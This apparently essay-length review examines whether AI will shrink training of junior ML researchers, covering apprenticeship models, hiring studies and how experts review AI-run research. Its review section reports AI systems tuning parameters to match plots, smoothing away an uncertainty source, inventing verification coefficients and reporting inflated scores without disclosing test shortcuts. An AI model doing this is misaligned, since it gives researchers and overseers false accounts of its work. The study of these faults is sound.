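AI changes this bargain in two ways. Novices need to know more before their work has any value, because AI does the simple tasks almost for free. *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), a Kellogg Insight article based on the research, calls this minimum the floor. AI may also raise the ceiling, which is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. Rayo describes the outcome as a race between the floor and the ceiling.

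Garicano and Rayo's main result depends on the ratio of the ceiling to the floor, which they call the expertise leverage ratio. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training lasts a fixed time and is at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI. If it is below e, the expert has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI threaten to end apprenticeships altogether. The 2025 version defines the floor as what AI produces on its own, while a later version of *Training in the Age of AI* defines it as the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

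It is not obvious why e should matter, but a simpler version of the bargain produces the same number. Let a trained person produce V a year, let both sides discount the future at rate r, and let the novice work unpaid for T years. A novice who can already produce y could leave and earn y every year, which is worth y/r. Staying leads to an income of V a year, but only when training ends. The expert teaches just fast enough to keep the novice from leaving, so at time t the novice's output is

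y(t) = V × e^(−r(T − t)).

The expert keeps this output until training ends. Discounted back to the start, it adds up to T × V × e^(−rT), where T is the length of training, V is a trained person's output and r is the discount rate. This total is largest when T = 1/r, which puts the novice's output on the first day at V/e, or about 37% of a trained person's. If AI alone produces less than that, the plan doesn't change, because the novice already starts above AI's level. If AI produces more, the expert has to bring the novice up to AI's level at the start, and can charge only for teaching the rest.

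The table works this out for a discount rate of 20% a year. The outputs are invented.

| Situation | AI alone | Trained person | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 100 | – | 5.0 years | 184 |
| Weak AI | 20 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 years | 184 |
| Strong AI | 60 | 100 | 1.7 | 2.6 years | 153 |
| AI close to an expert | 90 | 100 | 1.1 | 0.5 years | 47 |
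| Strong AI that also helps experts | 60 | 150 | 2.5 | 4.6 years | 275 |

In the last row, the ratio is below e, but the expert still gains more than without AI. A ratio above e is enough to keep training as profitable as before, but training can continue at a lower ratio. If teaching costs the expert 100 in lost time, training is unprofitable only in the fourth row.

For an ML lab, the ratio would compare what a senior researcher produces using agents with what the agents produce alone. In mid-2026, people still often had to step in when OpenAI's agents worked on longer tasks, which suggests a gap but doesn't show how large it was. The gap may already be small for routine ablations, but it is probably still large for choosing which problem to work on.

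Changes outside the technology could reverse a collapse in training. Kellogg Insight mentions public grants or loans, and contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for a period after training, though someone has to pay for either. Rayo prefers better education, so that newcomers can already do more than AI alone when they start work. In ML, this would move part of the training from labs to universities, which also have to find supervisors and computing time.

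### Ide: fewer places with the best mentors

A field can lose expertise even if every junior still finds a job. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, reaches this result with a model of a whole economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Experts differ in skill, and each novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert they worked for.

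Each expert runs one project made up of N routine tasks. Machines can do I of them, and novices do the rest. An expert with skill q produces

q × m^I × h^(N − I),

where m is a machine's productivity and h is a novice's, with m larger than h. Each expert therefore needs N − I novices, and Ide assumes that this number is more than one. The best experts pass on their skill to several people, while the weakest can't afford novices and drop out. The next generation is more skilled as a result, and in the long run output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ per generation. The exponent θ, between 0 and 1, is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

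Now suppose that AI automates a further Δ tasks. Compared with an economy where this didn't happen, output t generations later is higher or lower by the factor

(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(−(1 − θ)) × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θt).

The first term is the gain from using better machines. The second is also a gain, because novices whom the top experts no longer need go to work for weaker experts, who can now run their own projects. The third term starts at one and shrinks with every generation, because the novices who moved have learned from worse mentors and become worse mentors themselves.

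With the values Ide uses in his illustrations (N = 2.7, I = 1, m = 2, h = 1, θ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.5), output is immediately 68% higher than it would have been otherwise. It is 41% higher after one generation and 19% higher after two, but the gain is gone after three, and output is 16% lower after four. Ide treats each generation as ten years when discounting, so the gain lasts about 30 years. The size and timing of the loss depend on these illustrative values.

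The top experts may automate too much because novices can't pay them to do otherwise. Suppose a novice would earn 200 more over a career by training with a leading expert, who would gain 50 by using a machine instead. Both would be better off if the novice paid the expert 100 for the training. But the novice has no savings and can't borrow against skills that a bank can neither inspect nor repossess. The most the novice can offer is to work for nothing, which Ide takes to include working very long hours at low effective pay. The expert therefore has no reason to consider the novice's future earnings, and buys the machine. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight it gives to later generations.

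Several changes would reverse the result:

- Experts could use the time that AI saves them to run more projects, and so take on more novices in total. This requires AI to reduce supervision a great deal. If checking novices' work is the bottleneck, faster machines free none of the expert's time.
- New technology could create tasks that only people can do, so that the best experts hire more novices.
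- AI could automate only tasks that teach nothing. In ML, these would include fixing software versions and clearing full disks.
- An expert with fewer novices might teach each of them better.

Ide also suggests that AI might teach tacit knowledge itself, through many examples and guidance on demand. Ide's economic model assumes that juniors learn it from an expert, so it doesn't show how likely AI is to teach it.

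Some evidence from other settings suggests that the first mentor or workplace matters. Ide cites Oyer (2006), who found that economists entering a weak academic job market started in lower-ranked posts and were less productive in research long afterwards. Emanuel and colleagues (2026) studied a large company whose offices closed and later reopened. They found that younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Neither study concerns AI, but academic economists and software engineers are closer to ML researchers than most workers are.

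The assumption that a novice copies one expert's skill exactly is much too simple for ML, where newcomers also learn from published papers, open code and each other. Losing a place with a leading researcher would therefore probably do less harm than in the model. But places in the strongest groups are scarce, and juniors who don't get one miss what those groups know but never write down.

According to Ide, Afrouzi and colleagues (2026) study how automation and new tasks affect learning by doing and the move from worker to manager. If people become good managers by first doing the work, a firm that automates entry-level tasks would later be short of managers, unless new tasks gave people another way to learn. An ML group is in a similar position when its senior researchers direct agents doing work that the researchers once did themselves. In Ide's own model, by contrast, every novice keeps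 working, and the damage comes from whom they work with.

### Other ways of paying for practice

If juniors' routine work no longer pays for their training, someone could pay for practice directly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this as a shift from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice". In its model, expertise combines theory and practical work in proportions that vary by field. When routine work disappears, the supply of new experts shrinks faster in fields that depend more on practical work. The paper expresses hope that AI will replace the lost practice with realistic simulations tailored to each learner.

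ML is unusually well suited to simulated training, because an exercise such as the planted leak suggested earlier is almost the same as the job. But a simulated experiment brings in no revenue, so the lab in the first example would still spend 100 to get back 75 unless simulation also made training much cheaper. If trainees had to pay instead, the field might lose talented people who couldn't afford it.

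*The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes "frontier apprenticeship", in which firms keep some real work for juniors to do unaided, chosen from the tasks that AI does not yet cover. The quality of the work suffers immediately and the benefit comes years later, so a manager judged on this year's results has little reason to agree. The paper may overstate this loss of quality, as it partly acknowledges, because its model uses a single variable for how much AI helps with production and how much it interferes with learning. AI can help with the work while interfering little with learning, as the hint-giving tutor did in the Turkish school trial.

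### How long a shortage takes to appear

An employer that cuts training saves money at once but faces the shortage much later. Suppose a field has 100 experts, 5% of them leave each year, and five newly trained people replace them. Training takes six years. If employers halve their intake of trainees today, the number of experts won't start to fall for about six years, because people already in training will keep replacing those who leave. These figures are invented to show the delay and are not estimates for ML.

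The number of experts stays the same for six years, because the people finishing their training started before the cut. After that, only 2.5 new experts finish training each year, and after n more years there are 50 + 50 × 0.95^n experts.

| Years after the cut | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| 6 | 100 |
| 12 | 87 |
| 20 | 74 |
| 30 | 65 |
| Eventually | 50 |

Correcting the mistake is slow too. If employers notice the decline in year 8, when 95 experts remain, and immediately restore the old intake of juniors, the number of experts still falls to 83 by year 14 and doesn't get back to 92 until about year 28. Real employers may also overreact. Friebel and colleagues (2026), whose work Ide summarizes, find that an AI shock can lead to hiring freezes and then to swings in the balance of juniors and seniors.

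The field may not need 100 experts. If AI lets each expert do twice as much, 50 could be enough, and training 100 would waste people's time. The calculation covers only the supply of experts. Demand will depend partly on how much AI-produced research people have to check.

### Have firms stopped hiring juniors?

Two studies have done the most to support the idea that AI is already reducing junior employment. In one of them, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms that adopted generative AI with firms that didn't. According to Ide, they found that junior employment fell by 9% at the adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment was unaffected.

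Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared occupations instead of firms, looking at young workers in jobs where AI could do much of the work and in jobs where it could do little. In the 2025 version of their study, they found that early-career employment fell by 16% in relative terms in the most exposed occupations. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, they put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs 19% below that of their peers. Rost and Stephany (2026) report in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* that experienced workers show no comparable gap.

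These estimates are comparisons, so they don't measure how many jobs AI has eliminated. If young people's employment rose by 10% in the less exposed occupations, for example, a relative fall of 19% would mean an actual fall of about 11% in the exposed ones. Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, so a software company that hired too many juniors during a boom might adopt AI and cut junior posts without the adoption causing the cuts. Ide notes that both estimates hold after controlling for several economy-wide and industry trends, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

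Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be much smaller than the halving in the earlier calculation. If the intake of trainees fell by 19% and stayed at that level, the number of experts would fall from 100 to 95 after twelve years and eventually to 81.

Remote work might be responsible for some of the decline. Its effect is hard to separate from AI's because jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home. According to Rost and Stephany's summary, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI and falling junior hiring weakens when the analysis also includes remote work. This would make sense if firms find juniors harder to train at a distance, as the study of engineers' offices suggests. Newcomers would have fewer chances to learn from experienced colleagues in either case, but restricting AI wouldn't bring back jobs lost to remote work.

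Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American college graduates. This is consistent with the fall in exposed occupations, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a shop manager is still employed. It is also consistent with Ide's model, in which every novice stays employed. Ide mentions press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but there are no systematic data yet on where displaced juniors go.

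Results from outside the United States are mixed. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues (2026) found that workers aged 20 to 29 did slightly worse in occupations exposed to AI, but the difference could be due to chance after adjusting for remote work and the recession. Ando and colleagues (2026) found that online job advertisements across 110 economies fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that chatbots had spread widely with little measurable effect on earnings. By contrast, researchers have reported declines among young workers in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

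Together, the studies make it fairly likely that young people's job prospects have worsened in some occupations exposed to AI, at least in the United States. It is still unclear how much of this is due to AI.

### An experiment with managers

Rost and Stephany put a randomized question to managers in a regular business survey in mid-2026 and analysed answers from 1,435 German firms, about half in information and knowledge-based services and half in manufacturing. The median firm had 38 employees, and two thirds of the respondents used AI at least several times a week.

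Each manager imagined that the firm had a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. A random half were told that the work was standardized and clearly structured, and the rest that it required professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. Managers then rated how willing they would be to use AI instead of hiring a junior. Those given the complex work were less willing, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also considered human oversight of the AI's output more important, but only by 0.15 points.

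In the experiment, the kind of work affected what managers said they would do. The result can't be used to predict how many juniors they will hire, because the situation was hypothetical and a half-point difference on such a scale doesn't translate into a number of jobs.

Before the experiment, the same managers said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of both juniors and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger cut for juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted fewer juniors but more experienced staff. The managers' answers are a reason to doubt the hopeful version of Garicano and Rayo's argument, in which AI makes experts so valuable that firms keep training them. A firm that expects to need fewer experienced people has less reason to train any. But the managers may have expected AI to let each expert do more, in which case experts could become both fewer and more valuable.

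Much of a junior ML researcher's job is complex in the sense of this experiment. For example, finding out why a loss curve has flattened takes judgment and knowledge of the context. A lab would probably give AI the more standardized tasks first, such as running a list of ablations, and newcomers used to start with those. The lab could respond by hiring juniors only for the harder work, and they would then need to arrive with skills that the job used to teach. Something like this may have happened in software. Westby and colleagues (2026), whom Rost and Stephany cite, found that advertisements for junior software jobs fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, and that the remaining junior jobs required more experience and better problem-solving.

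### Posts in machine-learning research

None of these hiring studies reports separate figures for ML researchers, and the closest occupation they cover is software development. The number of juniors at AI labs, or in doctoral programmes, residencies and fellowships, could have risen or fallen while employment in exposed occupations declined. The AI industry has been growing quickly, and a growing lab can take on more juniors even if each project needs fewer of them.

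When a university or public funder pays for a doctoral student partly to train a researcher, the place doesn't depend entirely on the value of the student's routine work. This gives the student some protection that a junior at a company lacks. The protection is weaker when a professor pays students from a project grant and has to deliver results. One respondent in the survey of software-engineering researchers expected colleagues with AI to ask students for less help, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* raises the question of why an institution would pay a researcher at all when it could spend the money on computing time.

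Leading AI companies pay juniors well, so the zero wage in Ide's model doesn't literally apply there. Newcomers could in principle accept a much lower salary in return for training, but companies might still decline to train them, because trained researchers can take what they have learned to a competitor and senior staff's time may be scarcer than money.

Counting junior posts would only partly show whether employers still train juniors. If Ide is right, a field could fill every post and still lose expertise, because fewer newcomers work with its best researchers. Universities and labs would also have to record who supervised each newcomer and how much time they spent together.

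## Who will be able to review AI-produced research

If employers train fewer juniors, it could be years before the field runs short of expert reviewers who can judge whether a result is sound, including its code and experiments. Experts who recently checked AI-run research found serious faults in papers that looked finished. It is unclear how much their ability to find such faults came from years of doing research by hand, and so whether newcomers could learn it another way.

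### What experts found in AI-run research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading ML conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and rented processors. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

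One question was whether researchers can separate an AI model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, its internal parameters. The agent chose five traits, such as cheerful and verbose, and measured them mainly by counting typical words. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that the agent had picked the traits by hand and that its results did not hold up with ten traits. He also suspected that the measure was circular, because a model trained on cheerful text could use more cheerful words without much change in personality. The agent had failed to make the model misbehave in certain ways, and Africa attributed this largely to small training sets, because he knew that such misbehaviour is hard to produce anyway.

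The other question was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data when nobody knows the right answers yet. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, although he knew from his own work that these particular signals do fail. The paper gave two conflicting descriptions of the detector that the agent proposed instead. Nguyen recognised one as an existing method and the other as part of a different existing method. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

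In *vibe physics*, Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, describes faults that were harder to find. He spent the last two weeks of December 2025 guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle theory, using only text prompts. He chose the kind of problem he gives to second-year graduate students, and was confident he could solve it himself. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published his account, though much of it is unflattering.

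After three days, Claude had produced a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots. When Schwartz read it and its later revisions closely, he found that:

- Claude had adjusted parameters until the plots matched, instead of looking for the underlying errors.
- In a plot of the result's uncertainty, it had dropped one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, and then smoothed the curve.
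- The formula on which the rest of the paper depended was wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it.
- Documents that were supposed to verify the formulas contained invented coefficients.

Schwartz did not notice the wrong formula at first, and he needed hours to confirm it was the problem. He also had to tell Claude which standard checks to run, and each check exposed more bugs. GPT and Gemini caught some of Claude's errors, but in a few places all three models missed terms that Schwartz then found. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, so he still finished much sooner, even with careful checking.

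### Whether a novice would have found the same faults

The faults in these papers seem to call for different kinds of knowledge.

| Fault | What finding it probably takes |
|---|---|
| Concluding from a few failed signals that none can work | Careful reasoning |
| Presenting a known detector as new | Knowledge of the literature |
| Scoring a trait with the words used to train it | Knowledge of how measurements go wrong |
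| Ignoring that small training sets could explain a failure | Experience of running similar experiments |
| Drawing an uncertainty band that looks too good | A sense of what real results look like |
| Copying a formula from another system | The ability to derive the formula oneself |

The right-hand column is a judgement based on the reviews and Schwartz's account, since nobody tested what a reviewer needed to know. Courses and reading could probably teach someone to spot the logical leap, the unoriginal detector and the circular score. People seem more likely to learn to notice the other faults through practice.

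Ergosphere goes further and argues that Schwartz caught Claude's errors because he had computed similar terms by hand for many years. It claims that if a beginner had supervised the same project, the paper would have been wrong and nobody involved would have known. That is plausible but untested, since no beginner reviewed the draft. Having beginners review it would show how many of the errors they miss, but not whether Schwartz's advantage came from doing calculations, reading other people's, or being good at physics.

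The reviews in Kirgis's study have the same limitation. The reviewers had spent months on the question the agent was trying to answer, which few conference reviewers have done. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and had co-authored the study. Both papers were so weak that a less expert reviewer might have rejected them too.

The trial at Boston Consulting Group allows a rough comparison between novices and professionals. Without AI, consultants did much worse than data scientists on a task that included finding faults in an analysis plan. The gap suggests that novices have trouble finding such faults, but it doesn't show which part of the data scientists' training helped them.

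### Checking the paper, the logs and the code

Experience does little to help a reviewer if the paper leaves out what went wrong. Luo and colleagues gave two AI-scientist systems datasets in which they had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, even a perfect method should score only about 80%, yet two runs of one system reported 100%. The system had sometimes tested its method on part of the data or on data it had generated, and the papers did not always mention this. A reviewer who saw only the paper might have had no reason to doubt the score.

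The researchers then tested how much the logs and code help in detecting four flaws: a poor choice of benchmark, data leakage, misuse of metrics, and choosing which result to report after seeing the test scores. For each flaw, they collected 200 AI-run projects, half of which had it, and asked a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to identify that half.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
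| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects flagged by mistake | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The model did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Access to the logs and code helped most with data leakage, where the share of correct verdicts rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research.

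No human reviewers took part, so the figures don't show how well an expert would do with either set of materials. The researchers also inserted some of the flaws, including data leakage, by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, inexpensive model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

The false alarms are a bigger problem in practice than you would guess from the 74%. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submitted projects have a particular flaw. At these rates, the model would flag 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound ones. Only 22% of its warnings would be right, and somebody would have to check all 348 to find the real flaws.

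### Keeping hands-on work in training

Karamanis, the astrophysicist who writes Ergosphere, argues for hands-on training with a story about a professor's two new students. Alice works through her project by hand, gets stuck on the coordinate system and writes a plotting script that produces garbage. Bob has an AI agent summarise his reading, debug his code and write his paper. Their weekly updates look the same, and each publishes one sound paper. By the end of the year, Alice can look at a plot and sense that its scale is wrong, while Bob, without his agent, can do no more than when he started.

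Karamanis believes that reviewers often sense a problem before they can explain it, and that this comes from years of failing at the same kind of work. He doesn't expect better models to remove the need for such people. As models improve, researchers will use them on harder problems, and someone will still have to know what a reasonable answer looks like. (He has no objection to using AI to look up a plotting command, or to try out an idea.)

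Bisht and colleagues add that people do not spontaneously ask what the evidence would look like if their hypothesis were wrong, and that scientists develop this habit only after years in a research community. The paper is about AI systems in the natural sciences, though, and this point supports a long apprenticeship in general rather than hands-on work in particular.

Karamanis chose how the story of Alice and Bob ends, so it is not evidence for his view. The best objection to that view is that hands-on work does not guarantee good review and may not be necessary for it. Researchers working largely by hand published hundreds of papers with data leakage, and Schwartz overlooked a wrong formula in his own field. Medical statisticians find faults in trials of treatments they have never given to anyone, though they have usually analysed plenty of data themselves.

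### Training people to specify and audit

If scientists will spend their careers directing and checking AI systems, it may be better to train them for that from the start. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes the scientist's role changing from "executor to strategist". Scientists would set the goals, give agents clear instructions, and learn which results to trust and which to examine more closely. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds designing evaluations and investigating failures. It compares AI systems to laboratory instruments, which experimenters use well without understanding every transistor.

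Direct training could also be more efficient than apprenticeship. A student who spends a year on one project may see a handful of serious faults, while one who audits two projects a week could see a hundred in that time. Trainee radiologists learn partly this way, by reading many scans and finding out what was wrong with each patient.

The main difficulty is that auditors need judgement, and they may get it from the work that this approach would remove. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that junior scientists acquire tacit knowledge and judgement by reading papers, writing code and inspecting data. It calls for redesigning scientific education but is much less specific about how students would acquire that judgement if AI did those tasks. The comparison with instruments is also a little too reassuring. A laboratory can calibrate a thermometer and know roughly how far to trust it,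 but Claude's errors in the physics project ranged from a missing term to a falsified plot.

### Letting AI systems do most of the review

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that if AI greatly speeds up discovery, individual scientists may be unable to review a large enough share of the work in their own field. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because a thorough review took experts days. An AI reviewer can read every line of a log that a human would skim.

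None of these works proposes removing people from review, but Luo's automated audit is a step in that direction, and Kirgis's results give it some support. The agents in that study sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the hand-picked traits and the generalization from a few failed signals. Human review is also not a high standard to beat, since two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

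Kirgis and colleagues also point out a serious weakness in their evidence. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. The AI reviewer was more lenient than the experts, usually choosing "Weak Reject", and it listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

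Using several AI reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of the faults each model misses are ones none of them can detect, about 10% get through. Bisht and colleagues found that hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model. That experiment did not involve reviewing, but it gives some reason to expect shared blind spots, and Schwartz came across some in practice.

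### Relying on today's experts

Training a researcher takes about six years, and AI may learn to review research sooner than that. If so, the field could get by with the experts it already has, many of whom will work for another twenty or thirty years.

Schwartz provides most of the premises for this argument but does not draw its conclusion. He judged that AI could do a first-year graduate student's coursework by August 2025 and a second-year student's research by December. His "blunt extrapolation" is that it will reach the level of a PhD graduate or postdoc around March 2027. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that he showed a slide at a conference session for young physicists, predicting that AI will keep getting better at physics and that "We will not."

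The forecast extrapolates from two data points, both one professor's impressions of one field. Kirgis's agents ran on a later Claude model than the one Schwartz used and still failed at open-ended ML research, although that is a harder test than a well-defined calculation. Today's experts may also become less useful over time. They could lose skills they no longer practise, and methods invented in 2032 may be as unfamiliar to them as to anyone else. If the forecast is wrong, the field will have to wait years for new reviewers.

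### Where the answers part

Karamanis and those who would train auditors directly disagree mainly about whether good review requires having done the work. The AI reviewers in Kirgis's study, which had learned largely from text, could name most of the faults but were poor at telling which ones were fatal. Perhaps people can likewise learn what can go wrong by reading, but need practical experience to judge how much it matters. That would explain why both sides can point to supporting examples, but it is a guess based on two papers.

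Researchers also don't know whether auditing can be taught directly. The trial with empathic messages suggests that practice with feedback can build some skills quickly. But a course in auditing can cover only the faults its teachers have thought of. Schwartz, who was used to checking students' work, remarks that no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. The faults may change with each new model, so auditors would need to understand the research well enough to recognise faults they had never been shown.

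How soon anyone can trust AI review depends on the field. DeBardeleben describes 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. For those proofs, people mainly need to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. ML has no equivalent program for checking whether a benchmark measures the right thing or whether the comparison with a baseline is fair. To find out how far to trust an AI reviewer of ML papers, researchers would have to test it on a mix of sound and faulty papers and count its misses and false alarms. People who already know which papers are sound would have to choose them, so even a move to AI review needs some human experts at the start.

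People may keep reviewing research even after AI becomes better at it, because someone has to be accountable for the results. DeBardeleben argues that institutions can't hold current AI agents accountable the way they do people. Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server's rules forbade it because a language model can't take responsibility, and he agreed that this was a good point. But human sign-off does little for the quality of research if the person signing off can't follow the work.

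Uncertainty about when AI will take over reviewing is a reason to keep training people. Suppose the loss from lacking a reviewer when the field needs one is five times the expense of training one. Training is then worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance that the field will still need human reviewers when the trainee finishes. Someone who is 70% sure that AI will have taken over by then should still want to train some people. The ratio is invented, but people would need to be very confident that AI will take over before they could justify stopping training altogether.

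### Training proposals

A group that wants its juniors to become good reviewers could have them start by reproducing a known result, as the professor does in Karamanis's story. A newcomer might get a short paper, without its code, whose experiments run on a single processor. They would rebuild the method without an AI agent. Before each run, they would write down the score they expect and what a different score would mean. At the end, they would compare their code with the original and explain each difference.

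The student may keep adjusting settings until the number matches, as Claude did with Schwartz's plots. A supervisor could guard against this by occasionally choosing a paper whose result is known not to replicate, without telling the student. No one seems to have tested whether ML students who do such replications become better reviewers. The Trio experiment gives indirect evidence that they might, since the people who worked without AI were better at finding bugs afterwards, but it covered about half an hour of work.

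AI-free periods are easier to arrange. A group could ask newcomers to write their first training loop and evaluation without AI, or set aside one day a week for unassisted work. It could also hold an exam twice a year, giving each person two hours on a computer without AI to find out why an unfamiliar pipeline gives a suspicious score. Someone would have to supervise, because in two of the Trio pilots at least a quarter of the control group used AI despite instructions not to.

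The evidence on such examinations comes from programming contests and the maths placement test, not from research groups. It suggests that supervisors could learn something from an examination that they can no longer learn from finished projects. No one has tested whether an examination would also lead ML students to learn more.

Trainees would practise the auditor's job most directly through review drills with planted errors. A senior researcher takes a set of AI-written reports with their code and logs, inserts one fault into each of about half of them, and leaves the rest unchanged. Luo and colleagues made some of their test cases this way, for example by including the test data in the training data and altering the logs to match. The trainee has an hour per report to give a verdict, point to the evidence and name the next experiment. Afterwards, they see the answer and discuss what they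 missed. Beginners could have an assistant that is given the fault but offers only hints.

The group would need to count false alarms, because someone who calls every report faulty will never miss a fault. One simple score is the share of faulty reports caught minus the share of sound ones wrongly flagged. Luo's AI detector scored about 3 points on this measure from papers alone and 48 with the logs and code, and trainees could compare their own scores with these. A few drills are not enough to rank people, because a trainee who catches seven faults out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

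Planted faults are tidier than real ones, so drills should also include some real AI-run projects. Kirgis and colleagues have released the expert reviews from their study and, for the paper on personality traits, the agent's files and logs. A student could review that paper and then compare their review with Africa's. But Luo's team used planted faults to test software, and there seems to be no study of whether such drills make ML researchers better at review.

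The least time-consuming proposal is to have juniors explain their code to a supervisor. Once a week, the supervisor opens a junior's project, picks a function and asks what it is for, why it comes at that point, and how changing it would affect the score. Ten minutes is enough for two or three questions. The supervisor should not reveal the function in advance, since the junior could then memorise an explanation from an AI.

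The web-game experiment partly tested this idea. Questioning the students who used agents revealed gaps in their understanding that were not visible in their finished programs. But the students did not know they would be questioned. Juniors who expect questions every week might read an agent's code more carefully or write more of the code themselves, though nobody appears to have measured this. Their answers would at least show a supervisor which parts of a project nobody in the group understands.
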